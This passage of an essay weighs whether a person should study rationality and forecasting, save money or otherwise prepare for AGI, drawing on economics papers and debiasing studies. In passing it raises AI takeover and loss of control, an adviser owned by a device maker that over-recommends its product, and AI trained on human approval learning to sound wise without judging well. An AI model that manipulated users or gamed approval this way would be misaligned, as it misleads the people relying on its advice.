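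The short course does so well because, in the example, each of its hours is worth 12.5 hours in futures where choices matter, compared with 4 for the long course. Early hours often teach the most, since a person can quickly learn that AI systems can be confidently wrong, or that the forecasts they are 90% sure of come true only 70% of the time. But if Critch is right that only full-time study produces real understanding, the first 40 hours might be worth almost nothing, and Ruth would have to choose between a large commitment and none.

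Surveys can't establish the true percentage. For someone who agrees with the student that an AI takeover is more likely than not, preparation could help in less than half of possible futures, and a long course is better than a short one only if choices matter in most of those. The same is roughly true for someone who is more hopeful about survival but expects AI to change little.

### What money would buy

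Even in futures where private preparation helps, Ruth might need something other than better judgement. If money decides who does well after AGI, she should spend her evenings working overtime. At a hypothetical £20 an hour after tax, her 300 hours a year would add £6,000 to her savings.

L Rudolf L's *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024) is the best-known argument for the importance of capital. It starts from the difficulty of buying talent today. Employers who lack a skill find it hard to recognise in others, brilliant people are scarce, and many of them care more about their own projects than about pay. AI would remove these obstacles. A company with one excellent AI researcher could run as many copies as it could afford and have them work on whatever it liked. Money would then buy results more directly than it does now, while people who started without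 any would lose the usual ways to rise, such as founding a company or making a name in science. L Rudolf L's best case resembles a much richer but more unequal and static Norway, where everyone lives comfortably and hardly anyone can change their position.

Many readers took this as advice to save. L Rudolf L had already written that it would be sad if anyone joined a quantitative finance firm because of the essay, and later complained that the discussion was mostly about whether individuals should save. L Rudolf L accepts that personal finance over the next two to ten years matters more if the essay's argument is right, but mainly advises attempting something ambitious now, while people without money still can.

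Scott Alexander's reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, opens with a summary based on the assumption that everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. If Ruth has £10,000, her neighbour has £1 million, and both fortunes grow by 50% a year, then after ten years Ruth has about £577,000 and her neighbour has about £57.7 million. The neighbour is still a hundred times richer, but Ruth has gone from a small emergency fund to what would be a comfortable fortune today. She should be pleased if she wanted to be well off, but not if she wanted to catch up with her neighbour.

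Trammell and Patel explain why such a gap might never close. So far, as wealthy people accumulated capital, returns on it fell and wages rose, because a third hammer is not much use to a person with two hands. Once robots can do the work, more capital no longer raises wages, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Income and wealth are already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42 and wealth scores 0.75. Trammell and Patel put share ownership well above 0.9. They also doubt that everyone would earn the same return, because the fastest-growing companies are often private and open only to large investors.

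They advise people who want a noticeable share of that future to start accumulating early, get into private AI firms and take unusually large risks, but warn that anyone who does this will probably go bust. This advice is only for readers who care about their place in the distribution rather than their absolute budget, so Ruth, who wants enough money for a long and pleasant life, has little reason to take it. They also expect redistribution to become easier in one respect as long as democracy lasts, because a government would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to make them work hard. Taxing capital would be difficult, though, because it can easily move abroad. A commenter under the essay thought that even the rich were too confident, because AI systems could end up owning nearly all the capital.

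Studying finance wouldn't help Ruth much in the world Trammell and Patel describe. They expect AI to give equally good investment advice to everyone who can spend the same amount on it, except during an early period when some investors still profit from private knowledge. How much she had saved and how much risk she took would matter instead.

Kokotajlo disputed the case for saving in a reply to L Rudolf L, and the student in *thoughts on the eve of agi* credits him with the argument. Kokotajlo thinks savings may not survive the arrival of AGI, because a war could destroy them, people could lose control of AI, or whoever controlled it could give wealth to their favourites. If they did survive, Ruth's personal wants would probably be so cheap to satisfy that the extra money would hardly matter. Moving from a cheap flat to a nice house improves a person's life today far more than moving from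 half a planet to a whole one would then.

Kokotajlo added that money buys more influence now than it will after AGI. He guessed that people were spending only billions of dollars on shaping AGI, whereas afterwards they would be using something like a hundred trillion dollars of savings to compete for influence. Another commenter made a rough calculation: if an extra $10 billion for AI safety lowered the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, $1 million would lower it by about one in a million. On those numbers, the commenter reckoned that giving now was about a hundred times better than saving to give later, although other reasonable guesses could reverse the result. This is a strong reason for someone with altruistic aims not to hoard money. It is less useful to Ruth in planning her own pension, except that she shouldn't expect the pension to buy her a say in how the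 world is run.

L Rudolf L found the conclusion about saving reasonable and probably correct, so the two writers disagreed less than many readers supposed.

Other commenters found exceptions to the claim that personal wants will be cheap. Twice as much money might buy twice as long a life, which would matter to anyone who valued their second thousand years as much as their first, unless the law guaranteed everyone the same lifespan. Money might also buy greater intelligence, better health or more energy. Ruth is preparing for these opportunities. If they are expensive, she will need savings as well as judgement, while if they are free, savings will add little. Having some of both would therefore protect her better than having only one. Because she has a salary, she can add to her savings without giving up any evenings, although she would save more by working overtime.

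### The years in between

None of these writers can tell Ruth how long it will take to get from today's economy to the one they describe. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, objects that they pay too little attention to the transition. This is a serious gap for anyone making plans, because they have to live through the transition whichever future follows.

The student expects a period before human labour loses its value when AI greatly amplifies what one person can do. Someone good at directing AI tools could have more influence then than before or after. But the same tools could make Ruth's job unnecessary. Before anyone offers her a longer life, she might have to decide whether to retrain, when to leave the housing association and how large a mortgage to risk.

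Observer holds that the AI already released would keep institutions and labour markets adjusting for more than a decade, even if progress stopped today. The length is a guess, and Todd's finding that GDP and employment have hardly moved suggests that the adjustment has barely begun. Still, the basic point doesn't depend on AGI, because an accountant can lose her job to software that is far less capable than a skilled person at most other intellectual work.

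Ruth could apply her forecasting practice by writing down the chance that her employer will cut its finance team within two years, noting what would change her mind, and revising the number every few months. If it passed 40%, say, she might start retraining while she still had a salary. Reading about alignment seems less useful for this decision, though it might make her more careful about letting an AI system handle her bank account.

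Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ruth will face decisions like these during the transition, and that the long course would then be worth another 200 hours to her. This adds 120 hours to the 400 she already expected, for a total of 520, which makes the course just worth taking. Her preparation would now have a good chance of being useful whatever happens after AGI. But if the short course were worth an extra 100 hours in the same situation, its total would rise from 100 to 160, and it would still leave her further ahead than the long course.

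How much Ruth gains from preparing depends on how long the transition lasts. If Lifland and colleagues are right and AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, she may have only a few months in which retraining or a better forecast could help her, and an emergency fund would probably help more. If the Institute's panel is right, she could spend twenty years making decisions about work and money as AI gradually improves, with time to learn from the early ones. A slower transition would make AGI less urgent for her, but she would have longer to use most of what she learns.

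## Whether human judgement would still matter

However long Ruth has, her study will be worthwhile only if she still needs her own judgement once a capable AI can advise her. Premise 3 is that she will. If it is wrong, she may no longer need what she learns about weighing evidence, just as accountants no longer need long division, which they once used every day.

People who defend the premise usually have four kinds of decision in mind. The first is what to tell a capable system to do. If Ruth asks an AI to invest her savings "safely", she has to know whether she means that the balance should never fall or that she should never run short in old age, because the two aims call for different investments. The second is whether to accept a permanent change to her body or mind, such as the life-extending treatment or the mood-altering device. The third is whether to make a long commitment, which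 would get harder. A marriage vow that covers fifty years today might cover a hundred and fifty, and a contract that puts one company in charge of her affairs could bind her for longer than she has been alive. The fourth is what to want once she has most of what she wants now. She might have to decide, for example, whether she would do accounts for pleasure, which she has never had to ask herself.

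### Why better forecasts could make judgement more valuable

AI could make these decisions easier without making them for her. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction uses known information to fill in what is unknown, such as whether a tumour is malignant. Judgement means working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. This includes knowing what one wants from a choice, but not telling whether advice is sound.

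Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose an AI puts the chance of fraud at 2%. The bank still has to know how bad it is to approve a fraud and how bad it is to turn away an honest customer. If a fraud costs £100 and an offended customer costs £5, approving the payment loses £2 on average and refusing it loses £4.90, so the bank should approve. If an offended customer costs only £1, refusing loses 98p on average, so the bank should refuse, even though the forecast is still 2%.

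The device presents Ruth with the same problem. Suppose an AI can describe perfectly what her life would be like with it and without it. If she reflected for long enough, she would endorse one of those lives, which is worth 10 to her, while the other is worth −5. She picks the right one with probability *q* (a new use of the letter, unrelated to the *q* in the formula for the five premises). Her expected value is

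10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5.

That is 4 when *q* is 0.6 and 5.5 when *q* is 0.7. Study that raised her *q* from 0.6 to 0.7 would be worth 1.5 to her, even if the AI's forecasts hadn't changed.

The same improvement would be worth less if the forecasts were worse. If the AI sometimes mixes up the two lives, Ruth gets the life she wants when she and the AI are both right or both wrong.

| How often the forecast is right | Expected value at *q* = 0.6 | Expected value at *q* = 0.7 | Gain from better judgement |
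|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

When the forecast is no better than a coin toss, it doesn't help Ruth to know what she wants, because she can't tell which option leads to it. As forecasts improve, she gains more from knowing what she wants, so accurate prediction can raise the value of human judgement.

In Agrawal and colleagues' own model, judgement also takes time. A person chooses between a safe option, whose value she knows, and a risky one, whose value in a given situation she can learn only by thinking about it. Suppose that the safe option is worth 4 and that there are two equally likely situations. In each, the risky option is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 or −5. Suppose also that the delay from thinking reduces whatever she ends up with by a fifth.

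If she neither thinks nor has a forecast, she takes the safe option and gets 4. A perfect forecast alone still leaves her with 4, because knowing which situation she is in doesn't tell her whether she would like the result. If she thinks without a forecast, she gets 4.1 on average. With both, she averages 5.6. Half the time she finds that the risky option is worth 10, and half the time she takes the safe 4, which averages 7 before she loses a fifth to the delay.

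There are exceptions at both extremes. With these numbers, someone who thinks so slowly that she loses more than about 43% to the delay should take the safe option even with a perfect forecast. For someone who loses less than about 11%, thinking faster makes the forecast slightly less valuable, because the extra speed helps her more when she has no forecast and must think through both situations instead of one. Ruth is unlikely to be in this second group, since she would have to decide very quickly whether she wants another eighty years.

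*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), a later paper by the same economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, adds opportunity judgement, the skill of noticing that something can be improved. In their simplest case, a worker spots a further improvement with probability γ each round and stops when she fails to. If each improvement is worth *M*, the expected total is γ*M*/(1 − γ). When *M* is 1, someone who spots the next improvement half the time gets 1 on average, and someone who spots it 80% of the time gets 4. A tool that doubles *M* adds 1 for the first person and 4 for the second. For Ruth, opportunity judgement might mean realising that she ought to ask her adviser what happens if the company making the device goes bankrupt.

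These models show that judgement could become more valuable, but the evidence that it already has is weak. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), written for a general audience, relies on two studies. The first, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI helped the best scientists most because they could tell which of its suggestions to pursue. But in MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, two of the university's economists said they had no confidence in the data. The second study found that AI raised productivity in call centres by 14% on average and by 34% among new and less skilled staff. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say AI narrowed the gap between workers because they had differed mainly in their ability to predict the best reply. That is reasonable, but the study doesn't show anyone's judgement becoming more valuable.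 *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, concludes that people should now concentrate on specifying tasks, checking results and overseeing the systems. It finds support for this in experiments but hardly any sign of it yet in labour-market data.

### If the AI knows what she wants

All of this changes if AI can both predict and judge. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could exercise judgement, because outside some simple experiments AI had no way to work out what a person valued. By 2025, they accepted that generative AI also supplies some aspects of judgement.

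An AI adviser could know a lot about what Ruth values. With her permission, it could read twenty years of her messages, see what she bought and later regretted, and notice that she looks forward to quiet weekends but is happier after busy ones. It could interview her for as long as she liked and describe each possible life in detail. It could also compare her with thousands of similar people who had already made the choice. Ruth, by contrast, remembers her past moods poorly and has only one life to learn from.

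Suppose the adviser picks the life she would endorse on reflection 95% of the time. If she follows its advice, her expected value is 15 × 0.95 − 5, or 9.25, regardless of her own *q*. If she insists on choosing for herself, she gives up 5.25 at a *q* of 0.6 and 3.75 at 0.7, so the main benefit of her study would be to reduce the loss from ignoring the advice.

Agrawal and colleagues describe how this sort of replacement can happen. When a situation comes up often, people learn the best response, and engineers can build a machine that recognises the situation and responds. In very rare situations nobody knows what is best, so a machine can apply a sensible default. Human judgement is most useful in between, but when people exercise it there, companies can study their decisions and automate those too. Ruth will decide only once whether to live another eighty years, but that decision would be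 routine for a company with a million customers facing it, even though it feels too rare and personal for a machine.

After AGI, she might also be able to take a drug or get an implant that makes her better at weighing evidence than any course could. Her evenings of study would then have given her the skill a few years before she could have bought it.

### An economy that doesn't need human work

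Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with AGI, which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work without human guidance. In the model, the amount of any task that gets done is *L* + *Q*/α, where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power used on the task, and α is the computing power needed to match one unit of human labour. Today α is infinite for some tasks, because no amount of computing power can do them, but once AGI exists it is finite for every task.

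In these terms, α is infinite for judgement in Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 model, and much of the disagreement about premise 3 is over whether it will stay infinite. Restrepo assumes that machines can make decisions given enough computing power. He also gives decision making as an example of "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, unlike "supplementary" work such as crafts and hospitality, which can stay the same size while everything else grows. In his model, as computing power becomes abundant, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people may still do some of the supplementary work.

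People can still earn wages in this economy, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. If an AI could do an hour of Ruth's accounting work for £3, she couldn't earn more than £3 an hour, however rich the country became. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains at the top of that range would perform 10²⁸, about one part in 10²⁶ of the total, and labour's share of income would fall almost to zero. If half of all workers stopped working, he writes, "we would not be missed". He calculates that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources.

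This is a good reason for Ruth not to study judgement if her aim is to sell it. Agrawal and colleagues expect differences in judgement to increasingly influence who holds wealth and power. That may be true for some years, but in Restrepo's model of the economy it stops being true once judgement is cheap to automate.

But Ruth mainly wants judgement for her own use. Restrepo's model is about who does the work, and even if AI did all of it, she would still have to choose what she wanted, as a restaurant customer has to choose dinner. His argument that people wouldn't insist on a human touch does bear on her choices, though. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired. A similar adviser could help Ruth make her choices as well as carry them out.

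Restrepo distinguishes what AI could do from what is worth the computing power. The AI therapist in his example might take too much computing power to be practical. An adviser that knew Ruth perfectly might too, so she might have to use one that needed less. But even an adviser that was right only 75% of the time would do better than Ruth, who is right 70% of the time.

### Choosing an adviser

The most common reply is that somebody still has to decide which AI to trust. Suppose two AI advisers are for sale. One picks the right life for Ruth 95% of the time. The other belongs to the company that makes the device, recommends it too often, and is right only 40% of the time. If she chooses the better adviser with probability *t*, her expected value is 1 + 8.25*t*. Raising *t* from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about 0.8, a little over half of what the same improvement in *q* added when she chose for herself.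 Her judgement still matters, but she now uses it to choose an adviser, so she needs to recognise sound advice more than she needs to know what she wants.

This reply does give Ruth a reason for some private study, to learn who pays for an adviser, what its makers trained it to do and whether anyone independent has tested it. She might learn most of that in a weekend. She can still do badly with a good adviser if she overrules it at the wrong times. Margondai and colleagues report that in experiments, people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

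But the reply makes a stronger case for regulation than for study. If a regulator banned the company's adviser, or made advisers legally responsible for acting in their customers' interests, Ruth would get the full 9.25 without learning anything. When *t* is 0.6 she gets 5.95, so either rule would gain her 3.3, about four times what she would gain from study, and it would also help everyone else choosing an adviser. Most people already rely on such arrangements when they trust a surgeon whose knowledge of surgery they couldn't test themselves.

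### When checking is the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that Agrawal and colleagues misidentify what will be scarce, because AI systems are taking over the judgement that earlier models reserved for people. In their theory, people's limited capacity to verify AI's work and take responsibility for it holds the economy back. The cost of using AI to do a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which are hard to increase. An AI might write Ruth a 400-page assessment of the treatment in a minute, but she might need a month of evenings to check it properly.

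Ruth could ask a second AI to check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because AI systems often have the same blind spots. Suppose each adviser is wrong about the treatment 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, and their agreement is strong evidence. But if the second is wrong in 80% of the cases where the first is wrong, both will be wrong 8% of the time, and she has learned very little from the second opinion. This is useful for a private person to know and doesn't take long to learn. She should look for a second AI built and trained differently from the first, or for evidence that doesn't come from an AI at all, such as the health of people who had the treatment ten years earlier.

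Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing a lot of routine work. Ruth can spot a suspicious invoice because she spent her twenties entering thousands of ordinary ones. If AI enters the invoices from now on, fewer people will learn to spot the suspicious ones. Experienced workers may also make themselves unnecessary by recording what they know in a form companies can use to train AI. If this is right, people who learned their trades before AGI will have an ability that later generations lack, and some reason to keep using it.

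The evidence that the ability fades is weak. Margondai and colleagues review a study of nineteen experienced doctors whose clinics began using AI routinely. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. However, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly.

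The scarcity of verification leads mostly to advice for institutions. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund shared ways of checking AI and to make companies liable for the harm their systems do. They also expect businesses to insure the results of AI's work. If an insurer would owe Ruth a large sum whenever the treatment caused an illness that the adviser had ruled out, the insurer would have a strong reason to check the adviser thoroughly, and Ruth would only have to check that the insurer could pay. Their advice to individuals is mostly about work, such as becoming the person who sets an AI's goals or vouches for its results. That advice would help Ruth earn a living while such work lasted, but insurance would cover more of the risk in her own decisions, except for the risk that she had wanted the wrong thing, which would be hard to insure.

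### Decisions that come too early

An excellent adviser is no use to Ruth if she has to decide before it exists. The early devices may go on sale when the available AI is good at selling them but mediocre at understanding her. If she can wait for an adviser that is right 95% of the time, she can expect 9.25, compared with 4 if she chooses now at a *q* of 0.6, or 5.5 at 0.7. She should wait unless she would lose more than the difference by delaying, which is 5.25 at 0.6 and 3.75 at 0.7.

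For most choices, waiting does very little harm, so Ruth is best off putting them off. She can live with her present moods for another five years. But a seventy-year-old with a failing heart may not be able to wait for a better opinion on the life-extending treatment. Healthy people could also face deadlines because of lock-in. If the first users of an AI adviser had to permanently hand over their records, or if a government offered shares in a public fund only to people who chose a plan by a certain date, Ruth would have to rely on the judgement she had at the time.

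This reply gives the clearest support for private study, because later advice can't correct a decision that is already final. It applies only to irreversible decisions that people must make before good advice is available. A person may face very few of these in a lifetime, though one could be enough to matter. The reply also supports laws that give people time, such as compulsory trial periods and a right to have a device removed.

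Enhancement is a special case because a person has to decide whether to accept an improved mind while still using the old one. A trial period would help less than usual. If the implant made Ruth more satisfied with whatever she had, she would probably be satisfied with the implant too, so her approval afterwards would be poor evidence that she had chosen well. The same is true of the mood-altering device. What she would endorse on reflection may differ before and after the change, and an AI could forecast both answers perfectly without knowing which it should follow.

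Ruth can prepare for that by writing down, while nobody is selling her anything, which parts of her character she would never want to lose, and giving a copy to a friend who knows her well. A future adviser could then use the note as evidence of what she thought before the change.

### Whether AI will be wise

A good adviser on these questions would need wisdom as well as knowledge. Some wisdom consists of rules of thumb drawn from many people's experience, which a person can follow without knowing why they work. AI should be good at learning these rules, since it can learn from far more lives than anyone could read about. But experience is a weaker guide to choices that nobody has made before, such as whether to live to 170, because nobody can yet report whether the extra decades were worth having.

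For choices like that, wisdom also means being clear about what would count as a mistake. Two AI advisers with the same excellent forecasting record might both predict that the device would leave Ruth calm, content and less attached to her friends. One recommends it because she would be happier, and the other advises against it because she would care less about people she loves. Comparing their records can't settle which of them is right, because they make the same predictions.

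Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, discussed this problem on Forethought's podcast. The interview covered whether the philosophical and strategic competence of the most advanced AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. It also covered whether people must solve "metaphilosophy", roughly the question of how to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad, before they can trust AIs to answer crucial questions about the long-run future.

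There is a plausible reason to expect AI's judgement to lag behind its technical skill. Developers can train a system to write better code by running the code and rewarding what works, and they can check a mathematical proof line by line. They have no similar test for whether Ruth should want a calmer life, so they would have to reward answers that people like or that sound wise, and the system might learn to sound wise without judging well.

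But an AI whose philosophy lags behind its own mathematics may still be a better philosopher than Ruth. The gap supports premise 3 only if it is so large that Ruth's thinking, alone or combined with the AI's, is better than the AI's alone. That could happen for a few years if technical progress is fast. Her own thinking would also matter if people partly create their preferences by reflecting on them, because an AI couldn't find her considered view before she had formed it. Even then, she could reflect later with an AI's help, as MacAskill suggests, unless a decision forced her to do it sooner.

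The possible lag is mainly a reason for researchers to work on making AI wiser, since a wiser adviser would help everyone who used it. For Ruth, it is a reason to spend some time thinking about what she would do with eighty more years and which attachments she would refuse to give up. She does this on none of her three evenings. She may learn from scoring her forecasts how far to trust her beliefs about the treatment, and from alignment papers how far to trust the adviser, but she would still have to work out whether she wanted the extra years.

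## Whether studying rationality improves judgement

Premise 4 is that studying now builds the judgement Ruth will need later. Researchers have tested whether studying rationality improves judgement, but mostly on tasks much shorter than deciding whether to live another eighty years.

### What students practise

Suppose a builder tells Ruth in September that he can replace her kitchen before Christmas. If she were trained in rationality, she would start with the base rate, meaning how often other people's kitchens are ready on time, before thinking about what is different about hers. She would then consider the opposite by imagining that the work dragged on until February and asking what had gone wrong. Finally, she would estimate the chance that the kitchen will be ready by Christmas, say 70%, and write it down so that she could check her calibration later.

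She can also use the number to compare expected costs, as the bank does before it approves a card payment. If finding a restaurant table for Christmas dinner at the last minute would cost her an extra £200, a 30% chance of delay makes the expected cost £60, so she should pay £50 to reserve one now. She would also watch for motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether she likes the conclusion. If she has already invited her sister for Christmas, she might believe the builder because she wants the work to finish on time.

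Forecasts are the easiest part of this to mark. The usual measure is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Ruth's 70% scores 0.09 if the kitchen is ready and 0.49 if it isn't. If 70% is the true chance, she can expect

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

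If she had exaggerated her confidence and said 90%, her expected score would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. Someone who knew nothing would get the same score by answering 50% to everything.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be fairly useless. If seven of ten kitchens are ready on time, someone who gives all ten a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who gives those seven a 90% chance and the other three 10% has an average squared error of only 0.01. Forecasters call this ability to tell the two groups apart "resolution", and it usually takes knowledge of the subject as well as honesty about one's own uncertainty.

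### An hour of forecasting training

The best evidence that people can learn this comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in a forecasting tournament for an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Each year its volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course and gave the others none. The course took about an hour at most and covered base rates, common biases, averaging independent estimates and how far to move a forecast when new evidence arrives.

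| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 in probability, 113 in building scenarios | 152 | 10% and 11% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

An improvement of 10% would take Ruth from 0.21 to about 0.19. That is modest, but a lot for an hour's work, and the trained volunteers were still ahead at the end of each nine-month season. Mellers et al. (2014) analysed the first two years and found that training improved both calibration and resolution. Working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also helped. Ruth forecasts alone, so she might gain more from finding a partner than from adding a third evening.

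The experiment has some weaknesses. The project counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year, and the people who gave up in one group may have differed from those who gave up in the other. In the last two years, about two-thirds of the volunteers had done some postgraduate study and 83% were men. Still, they were adults who forecast mostly out of interest, so they are much more like Ruth than the psychology undergraduates in most experiments on bias are.

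The results give less support to Ruth's two forecasting evenings a week. In the final year, volunteers spent roughly four hours a week on their forecasts, about as long as she does. Both groups became more accurate during each season, but people who came back for another year were not significantly better than newcomers. Those who revised their forecasts on a question more often tended to do better, but nobody assigned them to revise, so they may have been keener or better informed to begin with. The evidence is therefore stronger for the hour of training than for the 200 hours or so that Ruth then spends forecasting each year.

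Base rates seem to be the most useful part of the course. In the final year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who had compared a question with similar past cases were more accurate. Some of this difference may come from the questions, because similar cases are easier to find for familiar kinds of events. Using the course's political lessons, such as thinking about the key players, wasn't associated with better accuracy.

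*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists training as one of several predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, knowledge of politics, open-mindedness, how long people deliberated and how often they updated their beliefs. For a decision about a life-extending treatment, the equivalent of political knowledge would be some knowledge of medicine, which Ruth isn't currently studying.

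### Training against particular biases

Forecasting scores measure accuracy but don't show whether a person reasons well about evidence that someone else has chosen. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tested training against six biases that worried American intelligence officials. These included confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people.

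Participants either watched a video for about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. The video explained three biases and how to counter them. The game put players in situations where they were likely to show the same biases, then showed them how biased they had been and gave them more practice. The researchers tested everyone before the training, immediately afterwards, and again 8 or 12 weeks later. Games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% at the later test. Videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. Participants also improved on kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered.

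These are large effects, but the participants knew that they were taking a test. Daniel Kahneman, who did much of the founding research on bias, argued that people may correct their thinking when something prompts them but forget to in ordinary life, where they get no prompt. Ruth, for example, might forget to check for confirmation bias while listening to a salesman for the mood-altering device, who is unlikely to remind her.

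Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried to answer that objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, signed up to play one of the games on a date of their choice. Some time in the following weeks, a different teacher gave them a business case in an ordinary class without mentioning the game. Each student had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite the risk of an expensive engine failure.

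The case resembles the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and from that graph alone temperature hardly seems to matter. A second graph shows the races without a failure. Students have to compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had.

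As published, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives this as a 29% reduction, but the abstract on the Association for Psychological Science's website gives 19%. The lower figure matches the two percentages, since 13.4 is about 19% of 72.2. By either figure, most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

The students chose their own dates, so those who trained early may already have been more careful people. The early trainees did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking. To check for this, Sellier and colleagues looked only at the 50 students who played within a day of the case, before or after, and who were probably more alike. The gap was even wider among them, at 50.0% against 85.7%, but a group that small gives a very rough estimate.

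It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. Of the 57 students who had trained at least 43 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race, nine percentage points lower than among the untrained students. With so few people, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and measured only one decision. Ruth would learn much more from a repeat with random assignment and several decisions over a few years.

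The students' written reasons suggest that the training worked by reducing the number of arguments they came up with for racing. Trained students gave 1.45 on average, compared with 2.07 for the others. They gave hardly more arguments against racing, even though they had learned from the game to look for evidence against their first idea. They were also less confident in whatever they chose. If Ruth reacted the same way to a sales pitch, she would think of fewer reasons to agree, but might still miss the best reason to refuse.

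One encouraging classroom result doesn't settle whether people can learn to decide better. Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) acknowledge in *Rewiring decision-making* that most of the evidence since 1972 has supported the view that people can't.

### A year after a workshop

Both of those programmes taught a narrow set of skills in an hour or two. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit with close ties to LessWrong, ran four-day workshops meant to change how people live. Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared what participants said about themselves shortly before a workshop and about a year after it. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Their average age was 27.

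Keys reports changes in standard deviations. A rise of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the original group to above 62% of it. Participants' use of effective approaches to projects, such as planning for obstacles, rose by 0.45. Satisfaction with work rose by 0.36 and happiness by 0.19. Income and working hours didn't detectably change.

The survey also included four tests of reasoning, which are closer to what Ruth wants. On three of them, the participants as a group didn't show the bias to begin with, so the tests couldn't reveal an improvement. The fourth was a logic puzzle. Half of the group got it before the workshop, and 34% of those who tried it solved it. The other half got it afterwards, and 43% solved it, but the difference could well be due to chance. The study therefore gives almost no information about whether people became harder to mislead.

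It can't show that the workshops caused the other changes either, because it had no comparison group. For example, satisfaction with romantic life rose mainly because the share of participants in a relationship went from 58% to 67%, but some single 27-year-olds find a partner within a year without attending a workshop. People might also sign up when their lives are going unusually badly, and many of their lives would then improve anyway. And someone who has just learned that planning for obstacles is good may be more inclined to report doing it.

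Keys considered these problems. He noted that happiness doesn't normally rise during people's twenties, and that conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year, whereas participants gained 0.24. If participants were simply improving with time, those who answered the second survey later should have improved more, but they hadn't. Following up with people from two workshops who hadn't replied didn't change the average effect. His evidence that participants hadn't arrived at a low point was a poll of five staff members, who disagreed with one another.

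This makes ordinary ageing an unlikely explanation, but people who travel to a four-day course on improving their lives have probably already decided to change something. A control group of equally determined people would have shown how much such people improve without the course. CFAR had run a randomised trial in 2012, which found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they could solve their problems. But it measured so many things in so few people that, as Keys noted, some of its positive results could have been due to chance.

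### The argument on LessWrong

Members of the forum have disagreed since its first months about whether any of this improves people's lives. In *Extreme Rationality* (2009), Scott Alexander asked what the forum's special techniques add to the ordinary good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He had gained a lot of mental clarity from them but could name almost no practical benefits. When another member invited people to list benefits they had noticed, only a handful replied. Alexander guessed that the correlation between these techniques and success in life was about 0.1.

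He thought willpower was the main obstacle, because a good decision is worth little to someone who doesn't carry it out. He also thought people reason quite well about their own affairs without any theory, just as a good pool player doesn't need calculus. For several days he noted his conscious decisions, and found almost none where there was at least a one-in-three chance that a special technique had changed the result. Ruth could try this for a month, and she would learn more about her own case than she could from any survey.

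A commenter replied that intelligent people make many predictably bad decisions. For example, they spend years training for a job to earn more money without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. Checking takes very little willpower and could save years. This answers the point about willpower well, though Alexander could reply that looking up a salary is ordinary good sense.

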